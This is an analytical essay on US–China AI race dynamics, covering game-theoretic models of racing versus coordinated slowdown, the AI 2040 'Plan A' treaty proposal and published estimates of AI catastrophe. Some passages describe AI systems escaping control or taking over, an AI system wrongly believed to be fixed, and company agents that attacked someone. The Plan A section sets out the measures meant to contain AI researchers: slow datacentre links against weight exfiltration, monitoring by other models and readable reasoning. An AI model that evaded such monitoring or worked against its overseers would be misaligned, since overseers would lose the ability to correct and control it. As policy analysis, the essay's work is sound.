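By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the White House is trying hard to increase the American lead. It tightens chip export controls, and its wiretaps of OpenBrain's employees expose the last Chinese spy. Officials also consider what an arms control treaty might look like, but most prefer to get further ahead.

In the race ending, OpenBrain's lead grows from two months to three, and the company uses it to keep moving fast. This is a serious problem for the idea of racing now and slowing down later. The extra month gives OpenBrain more room for caution, but by then its leaders think they have fixed Agent-4, so they see no reason to slow down. A government that has pursued a lead for months may also find it hard to give it up.

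In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses four months. Although its lead was only two months, it still ends up with the stronger system, partly because the government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to give OpenBrain the datacentres of other American companies.

The government's plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, while DeepCent has 10. With 20 per cent, OpenBrain could move half its computing power to safety and still match DeepCent's total with the rest. With 50 per cent, it could move four-fifths. Much of OpenBrain's room for caution would thus come from its American competitors' computing power rather than from going faster than China. The plan would also remove the danger that an American competitor will overtake OpenBrain during a pause.

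This would be difficult in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies' chief executives resisted. It would also give one company control of half the world's AI computing power, which would frighten many people even if the company's models were perfectly aligned.

### What companies have been willing to give up

Aschenbrenner doubted that companies would make such sacrifices. In the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, and he called their safety committees "pretty meaningless". For example, OpenAI, his former employer, had promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but it disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that OpenAI never kept the promise.

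OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes give up time. But these pauses followed visible failures, and a company that pauses after its agents have attacked someone might not pause over ambiguous signs in a test.

Anthropic had gone further and promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

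This rule is close to Aschenbrenner's position, applied to a company instead of a country. It makes sense for a developer that is tied with a less careful competitor, since stopping alone would probably let the competitor take the lead without making the world much safer. But if every company adopted it, two tied companies would both keep going, however poor their safeguards were, because neither would have a lead. The rule therefore lets companies move fast in the close race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

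It could also cut a pause short. Suppose a company is five months ahead and regards any lead of at least three months as significant. The company can pause for two months and may then resume even if its safeguards are still inadequate. Under the old pledge, a pause had to last until the safeguards were ready, but now its length may depend on how fast a competitor is catching up. The company also has to estimate its own lead, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the lead is small.

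In a paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. But in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of other leading American companies soon supported him. A company may be much more willing to slow down when it expects its competitors to do the same.

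### Why racing for a lead can waste it

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race damages the safety research it is supposed to leave time for. They use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its capability frontier (the highest level of capability it has built) stays within its safety range (the highest level it can handle safely). The developer needs safety research to extend the range, tests to show how close the frontier is to the limit of that range, and the ability to stop when the tests show it has gone too far.

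Racing weakens the first of these by shortening the time at each level. If a developer would normally spend six months at each of four levels, doubling its speed reduces the total from 24 months to 12. More capable AI helps alignment research, as supporters of racing point out, but a slower developer eventually gets the same models and has more time to work with each one.

Racing also makes tests less useful. Much safety research aims to find out whether a model is dangerous, but a company that won't stop even if it is can do little with the result. This argument applies fully when stopping is the only sensible response to a test result, and is weaker for research that leads to fixes a racing company can make without slowing down.

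Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice between racing and restraint as a game between two countries. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume, then change them to reflect their own arguments. They care about the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

| What happens | Racing view | With the added dangers of a race | If the winner may not dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
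| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the last column, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

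That isn't enough to make restraint the better choice. If the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and restraint 0. Restraint is never worth more than racing, so even a small chance that the rival will race favours racing. The case for restraint also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing when this country races, but only a 40 per cent chance when it doesn't, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.2. If the chance is 90 per cent either way, restraint is worth only 0.3 and racing is clearly better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is. In 2025 they argued that a true race had not yet begun, because governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced AI, talent still moved between countries, and many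 leading models were freely available. As these conditions change, restraint by one side becomes less likely to prevent a race.

### When a leading firm would stop

Fudenberg and Koh ask when a profit-seeking leader would choose to slow down. In their model, described earlier, the danger begins when the more capable of two firms passes a steadily rising safety threshold. In the outcome they call pacing, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader may race some distance past the threshold, then stops until the threshold or the other firm catches up. Once the threshold catches up, the leader advances only as fast as the threshold rises.

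Under this rule, the leader eventually gives up its whole lead. Suppose it is at the threshold, its competitor is two years of full-speed development behind, and safety progress limits the leader to half speed. If the competitor continues at full speed, it draws level after four years, and the two firms then advance together. A company may accept this because it continues to make a profit. Aschenbrenner, who wants to keep 18 months of the lead after the delay, would find it intolerable for the United States.

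The leader's choice depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 10 per cent a year, and its competitor's progress lowers them by 6 per cent. Safety again advances at half of full speed, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 2 per cent | The firms race |
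| 2 to 5 per cent | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 5 per cent | Pacing is stable, but always racing is not |

Above 5 per cent, the leader gains by slowing down for a while at the threshold, even if its competitor never does. Both limits fall if safety research advances faster. They would be 0.4 and 1 per cent if it advanced at 90 per cent of full speed.

In the middle range, a leader may race although it would much prefer that both firms slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader would get 0.3396 by slowing until its competitor caught up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it keeps the leader racing. If the two firms started level at the threshold and both kept to it, each would get 0.40. The leader races because it expects its competitor to race whether or not the leader pauses.

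The firms may also race because they have already gone too far. If safety advances at half the speed of capabilities, a leader that has passed the threshold by one year of full-speed development would have to pause for two years, and the risk would continue during the pause. The further past the threshold it is, the longer it would have to pause and the less it would gain by doing so. Beyond a certain distance, it prefers to race forever. This is a serious problem for plans to delay a pause until the middle of an intelligence explosion, when capabilities could leave safety research far behind in weeks.

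The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. The model is a worse fit for governments that fear conquest, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Leading without building superintelligence first

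A country can lead in AI without being the first to build superintelligence. It could stop just below the level it considers dangerous and stay ahead as long as its rival was further behind. The United States could therefore accept Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead and still refuse to build superintelligence until it knew how to align it.

Building superintelligence first might not bring dominance either. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, since it might separate roughly human-level AI from much more capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country may have to be far ahead, for example at capability level 30 while its rival is at level 15. A two-month lead amounts to only two levels if each level takes a month, but 15 if each takes four days. A short lead is most likely to be decisive when AI is advancing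 extremely quickly, but the leader is also most likely to lose control of its AI then, and so gain nothing.

People who want a lead first can reply that hurrying doesn't have to reduce the total time for safety research. Suppose the United States would reach the dangerous level in four years and China in five. The United States could double its speed, get there in two years, and then wait.

| Who hurries | US arrives | China arrives | Time for safety if the US waits for China | Time for safety if it doesn't wait |
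|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Only the US | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Both | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |

Suppose the United States is four years from a dangerous level of AI and China is five. If only the United States doubles its speed, it reaches that level in two years. China still arrives in five, so American researchers can spend the last three years working with much more capable AI. This is the best case for racing in order to slow down later. It requires China not to speed up in response and the United States to stop at the dangerous level. If China also doubles its speed, it arrives in two and a half years, and the American lead shrinks from a year to six months. If the United States doesn't stop, it has two years for safety research instead of the four it would have had without speeding up.

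The reply is even stronger if the United States increases its lead by slowing China down instead of moving faster itself, because chip export controls and better security do not take time away from American safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as part of racing, but their argument about lost research time applies only to a country that speeds up its own work.

However, such measures can provoke a rival. In *AI 2027*, after the United States tightens its chip controls, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. The measures also only delay China from reaching the dangerous level. If alignment is still unsolved when it does, the United States must build a superintelligence it may not control, stop China by force, let China go first, or have an agreement with China that neither will build one.

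## When rivals could agree to slow down together

An agreement to slow down would let the United States and China work on alignment without either falling behind, but it would also tempt each of them to cheat. The temptation depends partly on how difficult they believe alignment is, since getting ahead is worth little to a government that expects to lose control of its own AI.

### How fear can make restraint stable

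Suppose two countries each choose between racing and slowing down, and p is the chance that a race ends in loss of control. The payoffs below are illustrative:

both slow down: 3

this country races alone: 4(1 − p)

both race: 2(1 − p)

this country slows down alone: 1(1 − p)

Loss of control is worth nothing to either country, so a race by one of them lowers the payoff of both.

If p is 10 per cent, a country does better by racing whether its rival slows down (3.6 against 3) or races (1.8 against 0.9). Both countries therefore race and get 1.8 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

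Once p passes 25 per cent, racing alone is worth less than 3, so a country that is sure its rival will slow down should do the same. But if the rival races, racing is still worth twice as much as slowing down, however high p is. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are then both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow down too is above

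(1 − p) / 3p

| p | Racing alone | Both racing | Slowing alone | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | Racing is always better |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 78% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4% |

The more a country fears losing control of AI, the less it needs to trust its rival before it will wait, because waiting can avoid the catastrophe if the rival waits too. In Tan's model, by contrast, a greater danger gives a state no reason to wait, because its rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway.

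### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Now suppose the United States puts p at 10 per cent and China puts it at 60. The United States will race whatever China does. China knows this, so it compares 0.8 for racing with 0.4 for slowing down, and races as well, despite its higher estimate of p.

Both countries would still gain from an agreement they could enforce. Even the United States values mutual slowing at 3 and a mutual race at only 1.8, but it would be tempted to sign and then cheat, because cheating is worth 3.6 if inspectors miss it. If inspectors catch it early enough for China to resume racing on equal terms, cheating is worth only 1.8, so a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to remove the temptation. Even a country that saw no risk at all would keep the agreement if inspectors caught half of all cheating, so good verification can make up for a disagreement about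 alignment.

Countries can also misjudge each other's beliefs. If both privately put p at 60 per cent but each thinks the other puts it at 10, each expects the other to race and so races itself. A warning sign may not stop this unless both governments see it and each knows that the other has seen it.

Some disagreements may be too deep for one incident to settle. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose a costly agreement to slow it down.

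A large lead changes the payoffs further. If the United States were certain to win a race, racing would be worth 4(1 − p) to it whether or not China raced. At a p of 10 per cent that is 3.6, so the United States would refuse even an agreement that nobody could break. It would have reason to accept one only if it thought p was above 25 per cent. China, expecting to lose, would get only 1 − p from the race and would want an agreement at any p.

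In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a frightened China offers a pause and the United States refuses. Even if American leaders are right about China's intentions and its chances of catching up, refusing would still be a disaster because they wrongly believe they have fixed the AI system Agent-4.

### Stopping first or stopping second

An agreement also has to begin somehow, and each side may want the other to stop first. Jack Clark describes a 2026 paper on this problem, *Racing to Ruin*, in issue 468 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*. The paper, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms whose research raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A rational firm will stop if it learns that its rival has stopped, while an irrational firm never stops. Neither firm knows which kind its rival is.

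Trust here means the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. When trust is low, the firms always race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels, they may either stop immediately or race until the disaster, much as the two countries above may do either. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The probability that they do falls with the square of the chance that a rival is irrational, so halving that chance cuts the probability to roughly a quarter.

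More transparency can make stopping harder before making it easier. If a firm needed a year to confirm that its rival had stopped, waiting for confirmation would mean another year of danger, so a firm with moderate trust might stop without waiting. If it needed only a month, waiting would add little danger, and both firms might wait for each other. If confirmation were almost immediate, a firm would lose little by stopping first, because a rational rival would follow at once.

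Governments might therefore do better to agree to stop together on a set date than to hope that one will go first. Partial inspections could even delay a pause if each side used them to wait for the other. But the result comes from a model of firms that lose profits, and a government that fears conquest would probably need more trust before stopping.

### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

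Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. He also thinks a country could too easily break out of the agreement, start an intelligence explosion and win a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

In payoff terms, he thinks racing alone is worth far more than 4, and that inspectors would catch cheating too late. If racing alone were worth 10(1 − p), restraint would be stable only when p was above 70 per cent. Few governments are likely to be that pessimistic, and any that were would also have to believe that their rivals were.

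He would instead offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its internal affairs. In return, it would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. China might well agree, since it would have no better option. But by then the United States would already have taken most of the risk that a joint slowdown could have reduced. The offer might prevent a desperate last-minute attack but would do little to help align the first superintelligence.

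*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises other problems with Aschenbrenner's argument. He seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war before the United States won the race, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. He also assumes that the winner would still want a safety regime. But an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States, who might have little interest in such a regime.

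His worry about breakout is harder to dismiss. It would be less serious if a treaty kept both countries far enough from an intelligence explosion that inspectors could notice cheating and the other side could respond in time. The AI Futures Project tries to design such a treaty.

### A slowdown to 2040

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal by AI Futures Project also known as Plan A, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In this scenario, the American government makes good decisions throughout, while China does what the authors think it would do, including cheating when that would benefit it.

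The two countries first declare where their computing power is and pause all new training runs. Companies can still serve customers with the models they already have. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", in which developers publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. They keep the model weights secret because a covert project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

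Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. According to Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is around the level of the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). They can extend the pause if alignment is still unsolved in 2040, an option OpenBrain never had in *AI 2027*.

The plan assumes that alignment is probably solvable, but not quickly. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that developers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. He doubted that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but found it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking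 at 100 times human speed.

The plan depends on automated alignment research as much as Aschenbrenner's does. But it gives people years to find out whether they can trust the AIs doing it, and includes safeguards in case they can't. The AIs work in guarded datacentres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Models from other companies and countries monitor them, and developers keep their reasoning readable because they no longer have to hurry. These safeguards would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one is built.

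Kokotajlo thinks a race is more likely than not to end in loss of control. If p is 50 per cent, a country in the payoff example should slow down when it is at least 33 per cent confident that its rival will too. In the example, a joint slowdown is perfectly safe, but Kokotajlo gives even Plan A about a 15 per cent chance of ending in total catastrophe. Reducing the value of mutual slowing by 15 per cent, to 2.55, raises the required confidence from 33 to 48 per cent and the lowest p at which mutual slowing is stable from 25 to 36 per cent. An agreement that leaves a lot of risk is therefore harder to sustain, even among countries that would benefit from it.

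### Counting the chips

Verification starts with the advanced chips that AI needs. Only a few companies can design or make them, and most existing chips are in datacentres too large to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records and move nearly all of them to sites that both countries could audit. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, it would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new datacentre.

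China could still secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the agreement, according to the plan's estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The plan predicts that a covert project using so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is long enough for a ten-year plan but leaves little margin.

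Inspectors also have to interpret their evidence. A gap in the records could be an accounting error or the start of a secret project, and an official who wants the agreement to survive may prefer the first explanation. OpenAI's staff faced an easier version of this problem when they let their agents' cybersecurity test continue in June 2026, because they were inspecting their own company and did not have to accuse a nuclear power of cheating.

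### How quickly a country could break out

Open cheating may be the greater danger. A country might leave the agreement and start an intelligence explosion in its known datacentres. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that, without an agreement, going from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence would take only two months. Under the plan, the countries therefore pause for years at a point where breaking out would be very quick, as Aschenbrenner feared.

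Growth in computing power during a pause could make the race afterwards even quicker. Kokotajlo says that after a long pause, countries might race with 10 or 100 times as much computing power as they had when the pause began. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra capacity "dry tinder". If research sped up in proportion, two months of work would take six days with 10 times the computing power. Research would probably speed up less than that, but a government would still have very little time to respond.

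The proposed solution is for each country to build its new datacentres where the other can reach them. China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips there before they were captured. Both countries would then be back where they started. This arrangement, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, differs from MAIM in that the countries agree on it beforehand.

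This could remove much of the gain from breaking out, but it is one of the plan's weaker parts because it depends on each government letting a rival's partner host its most valuable machines and on nobody finding a way to defend them. Canadian voters might also refuse to host Chinese datacentres that the United States could attack. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so much computing power makes sense only if the threat of destruction is credible, verification works and covert projects are a serious concern. *Additional research for Plan A* considers tighter limits on computing power, which would be easier to enforce and leave less capacity for a breakout.

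The agreement's timing is also a problem. In the scenario, it takes effect in 2029, a year before AI can automate coding. Starting later makes covert projects much more dangerous, because their hidden chips could run better AI researchers from the first day. Yet by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, 2029 would be too late to meet the conditions the plan was designed for, and governments would have to start almost immediately, with monitoring equipment that does not yet exist.

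### Pausing or stopping altogether

Some people would prefer governments to stop frontier AI from becoming any more capable, which the people who proposed Plan A call Plan S. Their choice between the two depends on how hard alignment is and how long an agreement would last. They favour Plan S if the agreement is stable and more capable AI would add more danger than it removed, and Plan A if the agreement is fragile and more capable AI could safely help with alignment research.

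They expect such agreements to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI possible on equipment that inspectors could never track. The plan is therefore to solve alignment while the agreement holds.

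Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Plan A would probably fail. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he predicts that people using AI to work on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, which resembles the warning from Bowkis and colleagues about errors that look convincing. He thinks the right answer is that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it. Soares still sees value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to a shutdown.

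If he is right, ten years of inspections could end with both countries confidently building a misaligned system together. The plan lets them continue the pause if alignment is unsolved, but it can't ensure that they will recognise this. A shutdown avoids this risk while it lasts, but when it ends, a new race may begin without the alignment research that more capable AI could have done.

### Whether both governments would sign

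The paper argues that China would probably accept an agreement because it is behind. The agreement would give it access to American research and time to catch up, and without one it would likely lose. This follows the payoff example, in which the losing side wants an agreement at any value of p.

The same example shows why the United States might refuse. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see the agreement as a way to contain it. The two countries would still have this disagreement about power even if they could count each other's chips.

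A compromise might be possible. The agreement could slow both countries while letting the United States keep part of its lead, or it could compensate China in other ways, such as a guaranteed share of the wealth from AI. The United States would still have to believe that racing was dangerous. If it thought p was only 10 per cent and expected to win, it would see almost any concession as a waste.

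Kokotajlo says that leaders have more reason to restrain themselves over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, which rarely harm the country that owns them. He compares the cooperation he wants to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side worked together every day, even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The alliance shows that states that distrust each other can cooperate closely, but those two had an obviously dangerous common enemy.

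He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that China's progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. That would make slowing down alone less of a disadvantage than it is in the payoff example, at least until China began to make more of its own advances.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the probability that governments will adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 per cent. He told Axios that they published it anyway because it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

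### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Support for a joint slowdown grew quickly in 2026, including among people building the most advanced AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, in June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They argued that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. OpenAI helped with the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

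Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the petition suggests that many employees would be glad to stop if everyone else did, which is closer to the case where p is above 25 per cent. Companies that would stop on that condition mainly need proof that their competitors have stopped, while companies that would secretly prefer to continue would also have to face penalties for doing so. The petition is weak evidence of which kind these companies are, since signing is easy and most signatories do not decide what their companies do.

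Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for "an extra year or two". In September he proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others.

The length of the slowdown people ask for roughly indicates how hard they think alignment is. Aschenbrenner suggests about six months, Amodei a year or two and the AI Futures Project about ten years, while Soares would stop altogether. But Amodei may base his figure on what he thinks governments and companies would accept. If he expects trustworthy AI to do most of the research, two years could also be far more useful than it sounds.

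Donald Trump's government opposed slowing down. The president wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is true in the payoff example only if p is close to zero. In late September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The government's main argument was that rivals would catch up, a fear that many American AI companies share.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether China is racing to superintelligence. It finds little sign of this in what China says or does in public, and notes that American technology companies, which benefit from the idea of a race, have done much to promote it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, but the answer greatly affects what the United States should do. In the payoff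 example, if China would slow down, the United States should race only when p is below 25 per cent. If the United States wrongly believes that China will race, it will conclude that it should race at any p, and China may then decide to race as well.

The paper recommends that countries share alignment research even if they can't agree on limits. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both. Sharing could make a race safer but also more tempting. If it lowered p from 30 to 20 per cent, racing would be worth 1.6 to each country instead of 1.4 when both race. But racing alone would be worth 3.2, more than the 3 each country gets if both slow down. Shared research would therefore work best alongside inspections.

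The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel does not limit what either country builds. But if both governments used it to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack honestly, each would learn what had frightened the other and would not have to guess whether its rival took the danger seriously.

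## The authors' stated probabilities of catastrophe and what they advise

People who worry about AI often sum up their view as p(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These estimates reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon posted about his resignation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the probability at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher.

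Stated probabilities of catastrophe only partly match the advice in the three works. Aschenbrenner, who wants a large American lead, has given a figure of 5 per cent, and Kokotajlo, who wants to spread development over a decade, has given one of 70 per cent. These figures fit the expectation that people who give higher probabilities of catastrophe will favour a slowdown, but the two were estimating different things, and some of their co-authors fit the pattern less well.

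### What each author has said

In March 2023, more than a year before *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI within 20 years at about 5 per cent, which he considered incredibly high. He gave this estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on his blog, For Our Posterity. He does not appear to have published a newer number. In *Situational Awareness* he describes the risk only in words, writing that things "could very easily go off the rails" during a rapid intelligence explosion.

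Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that there was about a 70 per cent chance that AI would catastrophically harm humanity. The same figure appeared in the title of his July 2026 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Many people took it to be the probability of extinction, but Ryuta Hamamoto, who analysed the interview for the company TIMEWELL, points out that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control.

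The same confusion came up again in November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think everyone was likely to be dead that soon, but that people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless the AI companies slowed down substantially.

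In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for example under a dictatorship or after a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence.

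The other authors have said less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists Eli Lifland's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe as 35 per cent. The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI* describes Larsen as pessimistic about whether people will deal with misaligned and misused AI in time, but gives no number. Romeo Dean does not seem to have published an estimate.

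There is even less evidence of how likely Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, think catastrophe is. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article lists Hendrycks at over 80 per cent, but it compiles predictions about different outcomes, so it is poor evidence of what he meant. Schmidt and Wang do not appear to have given figures. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that one state's loss of control would endanger every other state, but this describes how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is.

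| Author | Figure | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About 5% | Extinction or something similarly bad from AI within 20 years | March 2023 |
| Kokotajlo | About 70% | A very large catastrophe in which AI takes control | July 2026 |
| Alexander | 20% | The first AIs that people could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | By June 2026 |
| Lifland | 35% | AI catastrophe, with no stated period | By March 2023 |
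| Hendrycks | Over 80%, second-hand | Unclear | Unclear |
| Larsen, Dean, Schmidt, Wang | None known | | |

### Different events and different conditions

In Alexander's post, the probability of "doom" depends heavily on what the word covers. It is 20 per cent if doom means AIs that want to eliminate humanity. He gives the other permanent losses a 30 per cent chance in the remaining 80 per cent of cases, so including them raises the total to 44 per cent. He thinks the chance of AIs that want to eliminate humanity would be 50 per cent if companies took only as much care as normal commercial incentives encourage.

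A reader deciding whether to race could therefore take 20, 44 or 50 per cent from the same post. In the earlier two-country example, a country that was sure its rival would also slow down had reason to do so once the risk from a race passed 25 per cent. Alexander's best-known figure, 20 per cent, is below that threshold, and the other two are above it. None of the three is exactly the risk used in the example, but 50 per cent is probably the closest, since companies in a race would have little reason to do more for safety than they had to.

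Aschenbrenner's 5 per cent raises a different difficulty, because it includes futures in which nobody builds very powerful AI. In 2023 he doubted that AI would ever fully automate a field such as scientific research, and thought it more likely to automate something like 90 per cent of the work. He expected unparalleled consequences only from full automation. If, for illustration, he gave full automation a one-in-four chance within 20 years and thought all the danger came from it, his 5 per cent would imply a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe given full automation.

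A year later he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. If he had raised the chance of complete automation to 80 per cent and left his view of alignment unchanged, his overall figure would have risen from 5 to 16 per cent. But he may also have become more confident about alignment, so his current figure can't be worked out from the old one. Either way, it is a mistake to quote the 5 per cent as his estimate of the risk from the superintelligence described in *Situational Awareness*.

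Disagreements about timing can look like disagreements about alignment, because people who agree about how hard alignment is can still give different probabilities of catastrophe in the next few years. In the conversation with Patel, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said there was around a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. If both thought such an explosion had a 60 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, Erdil's probability of catastrophe by this route would be around 12 per cent and Kokotajlo's more than 30.

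### Whether the advice is already in the number

A probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do about the danger, including whether they follow the forecaster's advice. Aschenbrenner was optimistic in 2023 partly because he expected society to react. He compared the situation to February 2020, when almost nobody in America took covid seriously, a few weeks before the whole country locked down.

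He was scathing about what people were doing at the time. He thought the world had about 300 alignment researchers, seven of them on the relevant team at OpenAI, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. He wanted billion-dollar projects led by the best researchers, and found the situation scary without them. His 5 per cent therefore partly assumes that people will do some of what he recommended, and officials who use it to justify doing nothing would make that assumption less likely to hold.

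Kokotajlo's latest statement has the opposite condition, since he says that people will probably lose control *unless* companies slow down. It is less clear whether his 70 per cent is the risk without his group's Plan A or the overall risk, which allows for the chance that governments adopt the plan. If that chance is 20 per cent (the top of the group's range), the plan would leave a 15 per cent risk, as he estimates, and all these figures refer to the same event, then a 70 per cent risk without the plan gives an overall risk of 59 per cent. On the same assumptions, an overall risk of 70 per cent implies a risk of about 84 per cent without the plan.

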